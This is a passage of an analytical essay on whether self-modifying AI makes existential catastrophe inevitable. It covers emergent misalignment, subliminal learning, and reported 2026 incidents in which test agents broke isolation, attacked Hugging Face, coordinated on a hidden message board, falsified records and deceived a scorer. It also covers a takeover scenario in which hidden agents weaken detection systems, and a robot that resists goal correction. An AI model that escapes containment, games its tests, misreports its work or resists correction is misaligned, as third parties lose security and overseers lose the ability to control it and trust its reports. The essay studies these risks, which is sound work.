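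Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the stored record of the goal itself, so that changing the record is the best way to achieve it. An agent might delete a part of its goals that it never expects to use, to save memory. Or it might benefit from adding a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so hurts the agent too, and letting its rivals see that desire. He thinks the first two are unlikely to matter much but finds the third more interesting. It could matter in a world with many competing AGIs, because one that began with peaceful goals would have a reason to make itself more vengeful.

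Goal preservation helps humanity only if the original goals were good. Omohundro gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, it will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. If the designers tried to correct its goal, the robot would have reason to resist that too, because a version of it with a different goal would no longer devote itself to chess.

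This, combined with the selection argument, makes early mistakes more serious. Suppose an agent with good goals guards them through 50 modifications but makes an error in the 51st. The new version would guard its new goals just as carefully and have no reason to restore the old ones, so people or other AIs would have to do the check in the example above.

An agent may also fail to protect its goals even if it wants to. Omohundro describes an ideal agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical value. If an AI stored this function in a separate file, it could improve the rest of its code without changing that file. But in a neural network, the same weights shape both what the model can do and what it tends to do, so training that improves a skill can also shift its goals.

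The agent would therefore have to test its successor, and tests cover only a sample of situations. If a successor takes no bad actions in 3,000 independent tests, its tester can be 95% confident that its rate of bad actions is below about 0.1%. A successor within that limit could still take up to about 1,000 bad actions in a million. This limit holds only for situations like those in the tests. A more capable successor might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

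A cautious agent could change only its notes and code, which it can read, and leave its weights alone. It would probably improve more slowly than a reckless one. Hendrycks expects the AIs least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest, so the goals of a population of AIs may drift even if most of its members try to preserve theirs.

### Emergent misalignment

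An AI's ability to predict the effects of retraining itself would depend on how far a small change can spread. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) can alter behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. In their original experiment, recounted in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

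How often models gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had selected for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment slightly. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open-weight models did so in both training runs. Each of those two had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four of the large models it covers, though it used only 240 answers per model version. If larger models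 are more susceptible, an AGI might be too, but a correlation across 13 models cannot establish that size is the cause.

Misalignment also tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven cases where an open-weight model became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training early enough to avoid this and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. A developer, or an AI retraining itself, would have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

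Some of the damage may be predictable before training starts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close various questions were to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answers tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Presenting the same content in another format, for instance by turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

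Li and colleagues also tested a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that other researchers had identified and that seemed to be similar in different misaligned models. When Li and colleagues took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. A detector designed for one kind of bad change may therefore fail on another.

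In all of these experiments, people chose the data for its flaws, and an AI trying to improve itself would have no obvious reason to train on insecure code. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite a case closer to self-improvement, in which training models to exploit loopholes in their scoring also caused emergent misalignment, even though the examples contained no harmful content. An AI that keeps whichever changes raise its test scores could accidentally reward exploiting such loopholes.

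Misaligned models look easy to repair on simple tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples restored alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes a similarly quick recovery largely to differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

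More seriously, Dubiński and colleagues found that a repair can hide the misalignment. They trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when asked to format its answers like the code in its training data, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In a separate experiment, models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples still misbehaved when they saw such cues.

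An AI that tested its successor only on ordinary questions would have approved these models. This is strong evidence that passing a standard test is not enough. It is weaker evidence about how often real training produces such hidden triggers, because the researchers planted the triggers themselves and so knew what to look for.

### Subliminal learning

A successor can also pick up traits that its training data never mentions. In experiments on what they called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model with some trait generate data, then trained a "student" model on it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student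 on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model, and that the signal lies mostly in a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training removes most of the effect. In other experiments, teachers have passed on capabilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

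An AI that trains its successor on its own output would often share a base model with it, as subliminal learning requires. Flaws could then pass from one version to the next through data that looks harmless, which would provide the retention that Hendrycks's argument depends on. Good traits could pass on in the same way, helping an aligned AI to keep its goals.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the channel is reliable. They trained students on 10,000 lists of numbers each and varied the size of the LoRA addition. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt,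 the rate was about 13%, against a baseline of 8.9%.

LoRA may not explain the original results with OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes the service as training all of the weights. If this is correct, LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

The experiments also mostly concern preferences for animals, which are very different from a plan to seize power. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that tests with a teacher that loves owls cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only a tendency to mention owls.

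Filtering training data is a weak defence where subliminal learning does occur. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that removing data with a suspicious meaning may not be enough, since the numbers that carry the trait have no such meaning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds that existing prevention methods require the developer to know which trait is being passed on. An AI checking its successor would have the same difficulty preventing the transfer of a flaw it did not know it had.

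### Finding and repairing bad changes

AI systems can also reduce misalignment in other models. Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results.

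A separate evaluator scored every method on several benchmarks. On each benchmark b, it calculated the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that the method had closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

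For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the problems but did not eliminate them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems that people had made proposals for. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and each researcher $150, so defenders could afford to run many agents.

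Another test comes closer to an AI building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten problems in the study.

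Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from cheating. The reviewer was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

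People chose the problems and the tests, and the operating system kept the agents from accessing the hidden benchmark. An AI modifying itself on stolen computers would have no such supervision. If it was already misaligned, it could use the same methods to make its successor share its goals more closely. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures have no benchmark yet, and that others may appear only after days of work. Those failures would take much longer to study, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

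Developers can also refuse to release a version that fails their tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. An improvement in one version therefore does not guarantee that the next will be acceptable, even when a well-funded company builds and tests it.

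The decision shows that internal tests can catch a bad version before release, but not how many faults the tests missed or whether OpenAI can repair the model. It also depended on OpenAI's control of the weights and the computers that ran them. OpenAI had used the same control earlier in the year, when it paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. An AI that retrained itself outside its developer's control could put each new version into use immediately, and the developer might never get to test it.

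## Whether one misaligned version is enough

Some misaligned versions will slip past their developers. The third step of the argument is that one such version is enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The simplest defence of this step is that if enough AIs make enough changes, something must go wrong. With that many changes, a misaligned version is likely to appear, but whether it can end human control depends mostly on its resources and on how soon people notice it.

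### Adding up small chances

Suppose that AIs make N modifications in total and that each has a chance p of producing a misaligned version. If the modifications are independent, the chance that all of them turn out well is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one misaligned version is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a misaligned version, the chance of at least one misaligned version is 63% after a million modifications and 99.3% after five million. If the chance per modification never falls and AIs keep modifying themselves, a misaligned version is almost certain to appear.

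Many misaligned versions would do little harm. One might be too weak to act on its goals, and another might want something that people find annoying rather than deadly. Let q be the chance that a misaligned version causes an existential catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe after N modifications is then

1 − (1 − pq)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Npq)

With p still at one in a million, the results depend heavily on q:

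| q | Chance of catastrophe after a million modifications | Modifications needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 63% | 690,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5% | 6.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 69 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 6.9 billion |

A small q does not guarantee safety, because N could become enormous. A thousand AIs that each modified themselves 1,000 times an hour, a rate Hendrycks considers possible, would make 6.9 billion modifications in about nine months. But adding a line to an AI's notes file is less likely to change its goals than fully retraining it, so p should be much lower if N counts every small edit.

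The formula also assumes that the risk from each modification is independent of the others. But many AIs may share a flaw because they use the same base model, training method or safety test. Suppose every AI uses a training method that has a 1% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each modification has a one in ten thousand chance of producing a misaligned version, and otherwise none does. The average chance of misalignment per modification is still one in a million.

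The chance of seeing any misaligned version in a million modifications now falls from 63% to 1%. But if the flaw exists, about 100 misaligned versions appear. If each acts alone with a q of one in ten thousand, the overall risk stays at about 0.01%. If they find one another and together have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises to 0.1%, even though the shared cause makes misaligned versions less likely to appear.

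### When eventual failure is certain

To say that humanity loses "sooner or later" is to make a claim about all future periods together. Let r₁ be the risk of an existential catastrophe in the first year, r₂ the risk in the second year if humanity has avoided one until then, and so on. The chance of getting through T years is

S(T) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_T)

Each risk already takes the earlier years into account, so this formula does not require the years to be independent.

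If every yearly risk is below one, humanity has a positive chance of never suffering the catastrophe exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. This is because the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r when r is small. If the sum is finite, the logarithm of S(T) levels off at a finite value, so S(T) approaches a limit above zero. If the sum grows without limit, S(T) goes to zero.

A falling risk may therefore not be enough to prevent catastrophe. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that 1% in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, the yearly risks add up to infinity, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But the total grows so slowly that the chance of getting through the first million years is still about 87%. If each year's risk is instead 1% divided by the square of the year's number, the total never exceeds 1.65%, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe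 is 98.4%.

Even if people knew that catastrophe was inevitable, they might therefore still know little about the next thousand years. By the earlier formula, the risk in a given year is roughly N × p × q for that year. If the number of modifications doubles every year and p × q only halves, the yearly risk stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. To avoid that, p × q has to shrink by more than half every year.

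This condition is demanding and favours the pessimists for as long as N keeps doubling. But limited supplies of chips and energy would eventually slow the doubling. Defenders can also change q, for instance by learning from a failed attack and closing the route it used.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to expect the risk to stay high. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and black ones by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. He thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing a black ball largely through luck.

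The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little capacity to stop crimes before they happen or to govern the world collectively, and people have very diverse motives.

Diverse motives matter most for the third step. Bostrom argues that for almost any action, however reckless or self-defeating, a small fraction of people would choose it. If one person in 100 million would destroy civilisation given the means, a world of eight billion contains about 80 such people. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons had been easy to make from simple materials. Deterrence would not have stopped someone willing to die, and the police could not have watched everyone.

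Self-modifying AGIs would add to this range of motives. An AGI could also be both the weapon and its user, so it could cause a catastrophe without a hostile person getting hold of it.

However, the hypothesis is weaker than the claim that humanity must lose. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade, and humanity could recover from either. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis is conditional on the world staying as it is. His possible remedies include better preventive policing, stronger global governance, and speeding up protective technologies while delaying dangerous ones. These have drawbacks too. The economist Robin Hanson has worried that a stronger world government could become a single point of failure.

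If somebody will always misuse a destructive technology, nobody can bring p to zero, but q remains open. To settle q, one would have to show that an AGI is a black ball, and that one copy, in hostile hands or acting alone, could do as much damage as the imagined home-made nuclear weapon.

### One version with millions of copies

A single misaligned version could run as a workforce of copies larger than any army. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than humans could overpower humanity if they were numerous enough and worked together.

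He starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He uses estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. He calculates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number would be equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

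People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects misaligned AIs to behave well while their numbers grow, and meanwhile to set up "AI headquarters", places where they can run without fear of shutdown. They might persuade or bribe people to rent property for them, or trick a company into thinking the AIs were doing its work. He doubts that a balance of power between many AI owners would help, because the AIs might side with one another against the humans. He expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars can begin quickly once people see a chance to win together.

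Karnofsky asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that humans consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. Under that assumption, q is plausibly high for a version that does a large share of the world's work, but it need not be high for every misaligned version.

The large N and the large q come from different situations. N is large if AIs make countless small changes to themselves, often with nobody watching. Each changed version then starts as a single copy and needs hardware to multiply. Hijacked household devices could let it make many copies but, on Zhou and Freeman's estimate, would give it very little computing power.

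Developers run few versions by the million, and they test those versions most. Suppose they release ten such versions a year and each has a 1% chance of being misaligned in a way that the tests miss. The chance of at least one misaligned release in a year is then 9.6%. That would be alarming if q were high for such versions, but the reason would be the 1% chance of missed misalignment in each release, not the number of modifications. Multiplying the number of stray variants by the q of a mass-produced version overstates the risk.

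### Starting with fewer resources

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that rogue AIs that replicate on their own would start with far fewer resources for attack than their opponents have for defence. This objection applies to the stray variants. In an online exchange with Seth Herd, another commenter extended it to a world with many AGIs, where nearly everyone other than the attacker would have one for defence. The commenter argued that real wars may favour the attacker somewhat, but not so much that defence is pointless.

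Herd replied that an AGI could build factories in a remote place and use them to build more, so that its resources grew exponentially without anyone noticing. The commenter answered that defenders could grow exponentially too, which would leave the balance between the two sides unchanged. Herd responded that the worst actors would start first, because responsible people would hesitate to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, over to military production, or to upset the world's existing distribution of power.

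The disagreement is about relative growth rates. Let the attacker start with resources A and grow at rate a, and let the defenders start with D and grow at rate d. If a is greater than d, the attacker catches up after a time

t = ln(D/A) / (a − d)

To catch up, an attacker that starts with a millionth of the defenders' resources needs about 20 more doublings than they do. If its resources double every six months and theirs double every year, it needs 20 years. If its resources double every month instead, it needs less than two years. If both sides grow at the same rate, the attacker never catches up.

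Herd's scenario therefore requires a large difference in growth rates and enough secrecy to sustain it. These are hard to achieve together, because a hidden factory that doubles every month soon needs a great deal of energy and raw material, which should make it easier to find as it becomes more dangerous. The scenario also relies on robots that can run mines and factories without people. Herd thinks these might arrive a handful of years after human-level AGI, and he accepts that nobody knows how such a contest would go. He wanted to show that the case deserves more thought, and he succeeds.

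An attacker might also win without catching up, if a cheap weapon could do enough damage. Ngo's objection also does not apply to an AI that never leaves its developer's data centre. Such an AI would start with some of the best hardware in the world, and people would pay for its electricity. The incidents of 2026 are more relevant to this case than to hidden factories, because most of the agents involved ran on computers that their developers or testers had provided.

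### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got past the isolation through an internal service that supplied them with software.

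The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). That paper summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

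METR's full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how the attack grew. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

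The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Early coverage, including Fortune (2026), described the break-in as a search for answers.

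#### Shared causes among the agents

The attack directly tests the independence assumption, which fails badly. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. If each had decided independently with, say, a 5% chance of joining, about 27 would have joined.

The agents ran on the same few models, read the same messages and shared a training history. OpenAI found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had become more common during training runs that contributed to the main model, because training had sometimes rewarded them. The behaviour of the 700 attackers is therefore much closer to a single failure than to 700 independent ones.

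The behaviour also depended on circumstances, so p is not determined by a model's weights alone. Most of the agents OpenAI started never joined the board, and those that did had usually received an impossible task. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in the test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get.

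#### How people found and stopped it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the software service to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

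On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that somebody had taken over the service with administrator rights. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and restarted its cyber tests two days later. The incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board, and by 8 July agents had built a new one.

The attack ended partly by accident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all of the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed separate suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, a week after the attack had ended.

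Shutting the model down took several more days. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family and shut that down too. Earlier, on 19 July, agents from a different internal model had found secret keys the first agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Removing a version does not undo everything it did, and another version may be able to carry on from there.

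#### What the attack implies for q

The incident is evidence for a higher q than many people would have assumed in 2025. Hundreds of copies cooperated without being told to and gained control of parts of two companies' systems, and their developer did not notice for days. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. This makes it more plausible that copies of one version would act together, as Karnofsky's argument requires.

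But the agents were pursuing a test score. They did not try to seize power or to survive the end of the test, and both companies regained control of their systems. The agents put great effort into deceiving the scorer, and at least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain falsified records of what an agent had done. Yet Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An attack by agents that wanted to hide from people might have been much harder to reconstruct.

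The investigation also had limits. The three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, covered only the dates and questions the company had agreed to, and could not run the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for q.

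### Breaches in other tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The isolation failed here because of a misunderstanding. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests, which a partner company called Irregular helped run, were connected to the real internet. The models treated the systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic stressed in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that Claude did not copy itself elsewhere or deliberately try to escape.

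Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes the three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was online. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped its attack after recognising that it had ended up somewhere unrelated to the exercise.

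Nobody noticed the three incidents when they happened. The earliest dated from April, and two of the affected organisations had not detected anything before Anthropic contacted them. The first search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, the company had searched about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

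These cases support the first half of the argument from large numbers, that rare failures turn up when people run enough tests. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate a developer has an even chance of at least one breach after about 16,000 runs. But these failures, too, were not independent. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, and all six shared the same faulty set-up.

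These incidents are weaker evidence about q. The models were mistaken about where they were, and they had no plan that continued after the exercise. The case in which the model stopped is mildly encouraging, because it shows that a break-in need not lead to further harm if the agent's aims are limited. The slow discovery is more worrying, because an agent that wanted to stay on those systems would have had months to act. Anthropic halted the cyber tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its set-up.

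The UK's AISI reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, again without the usual safeguards. Containment did not fail, but the model went beyond what the testers had authorised, and AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs.

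AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or 8% of the total. That rate is far higher than in Anthropic's records, but Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI counted every kind of unsanctioned action. If the 19 actions had fallen on runs at random, they would have affected about 18 runs, so a run that went wrong once was more likely to go wrong again. AISI found the actions through its own testing, and there is no sign in them that a model was trying to gain lasting control of anything.

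### Estimating q from these cases

Six incidents are now public: the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's four cases and the one at AISI. None led to a catastrophe. If the six were independent and typical of future cases, q could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Fifty incidents without a catastrophe would lower the upper limit to about 6%. Ladish believes that other companies have had similar incidents and not disclosed them. Those incidents would lower the limit further if they also ended without a catastrophe.

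Even a limit of 6% is hundreds of times higher than the one in ten thousand in the earlier example, so counting incidents cannot show that q is small. It also cannot show that q is large for AGI, because today's agents are less capable and none of these was trying to take over.

Dividing q into stages is more informative. To cause an existential catastrophe, a misaligned version has to get beyond its limits, avoid shutdown for long enough, gather enough resources, and then do irreversible harm. q is the product of the chances of these stages, each given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If the first two were certain and the last two each had a 1% chance, q would be one in ten thousand.

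The incidents show that the first stage is no longer a serious obstacle in badly protected tests. The evidence on the second stage is mixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* concluded that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments (copies that run without permission), but could not make them robust against active attempts to shut them down. OpenAI's shutdown in July fits that finding, since it worked once the company knew what to look for. But staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks without recognising what they meant.

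Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a more pessimistic reading in a personal capacity in August. She wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company within another six months. In her scenario, the hidden agents weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models, while the company hands more and more of its work to AIs. By the time the agents seize power, governments and armies depend on them too.

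This route avoids Ngo's objection because the company supplies the resources. It also gives a reason why the chances of the later stages might be much higher than 1%. But it works only if the deception lasts through several generations of models and newer models side with the hidden agents. In the July attack, agents readily helped unfamiliar agents running on similar models, which is some evidence that newer models would take the hidden agents' side. The attack offers little evidence that the deception would last, because the agents made almost no effort to hide from people.

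## How attack and defence scale when both sides can copy themselves

In the July attack, the defenders were mostly people, who took days to piece together what had happened. Step 4 of the argument is that attackers would still win in a later world where the defenders have AGIs too. The obvious objection is that defenders can also use copying and self-modification. If an attacker can start 10,000 copies of a skilled intruder, a bank can start 10,000 copies of a skilled security engineer and share any repair one of them writes with every other bank. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has similarly argued that good AIs will take down rogue ones.

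This symmetry objection refutes the simplest version of step 4, in which copying alone gives attackers the advantage. If copying makes skilled work a thousand times cheaper for everyone, neither side gains an advantage unless the two sides differ in some other way or the contest changes as it grows, both of which are possible.

### Resources and head starts

Defenders should start with more resources than an escaped AI, as Ngo argues. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes what happens to such an advantage as better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given standard. Training one image classifier cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Smaller groups can therefore afford older capabilities, but the largest investors use the same improvements to reach new capabilities first. These investors can then use their stronger models to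 find and repair weaknesses before smaller groups catch up.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how long that period lasts. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing power needed about every nine months, while chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given capability about every six and a half months, so one that first cost $1 billion would cost $10 million after about three and a half years. Other kinds of AI may follow different trends, and the period ends at once if somebody steals or publishes the weights.

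If the leading developer's own model is misaligned, however, the attacker has the head start. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that the value of a lead depends on how AIs grow. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. He thinks the worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies one side's computing power by 100.

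Let C be an AI's capability and g a constant. Under exponential growth, dC/dt = gC, an AI that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. Suppose instead that more capable AIs also improve at a faster rate, so that

dC/dt = gC²

If g is 1 per year and the two sides start at 1.1 and 1, the leader is 22% ahead after six months and 11 times as capable after 0.9 years. The curve reaches infinity soon afterwards, so no real AI could follow it for long. Copying produces at most exponential growth until chips run out, so the danger of a widening lead comes mainly from self-improvement.

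*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how one side might gain a large technological lead. If AIs did AI research without human help and made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival six months behind would then lack five years' worth of ordinary progress. The symmetry objection would be much weaker because the two sides would no longer have the same technology.

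### How more investment changes the balance

Even if both sides grow at the same pace, the balance between them may shift. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little because the attacker can go round it, so the money spent finishing the wall buys much more protection than the money spent starting it. In 1940, Germany took advantage of such a gap in France's Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

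In their model of an invasion, an attacker chooses where to strike along a front with 10 possible points of attack. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and neither side can fit more than one unit of force at any one point. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker gets 0.8 of a unit through. With two units each, it gets 1.2 through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker gets nothing through.

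Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and show that four conditions are enough to produce it:

- a defender who fully covers a point can almost always hold it;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point;
- at some lower level of investment, the attacker can probably find a poorly covered point;
- the whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

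The last condition already includes the attacker's weakest-link advantage of needing only one success, yet defence still wins at high investment. That advantage therefore does not establish step 4.

Full coverage is the condition most in doubt for AGI. A program has a finite number of flaws, but nobody can list every way an AGI might attack a society. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three effects of new technology: it can create a new form of conflict, change an existing one, or let both sides invest more in it. Their scaling result concerns only the third. Copying an AGI mostly increases investment, but an AGI that does research could also invent new weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest phishing, pathogens and terrorism for later work, so their result does not yet cover several of the attacks people fear most.

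### A model of searching for flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe also model an attacker and a defender who search the same software for flaws. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. Each side finds one flaw per unit of effort on average, until it has found them all. If the software has 100 flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable flaws when each side puts in 10 units, 25 when each puts in 50, and none when each puts in 100.

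The ratio R(D) rises and falls in the same way. If the defender spends 50 units, an attacker needs to spend only 2 to expect one usable flaw, so the ratio is 25. If the defender spends 90, the attacker needs 10 and the ratio is 9. If the defender spends 99, the attacker needs 100, slightly more than the defender.

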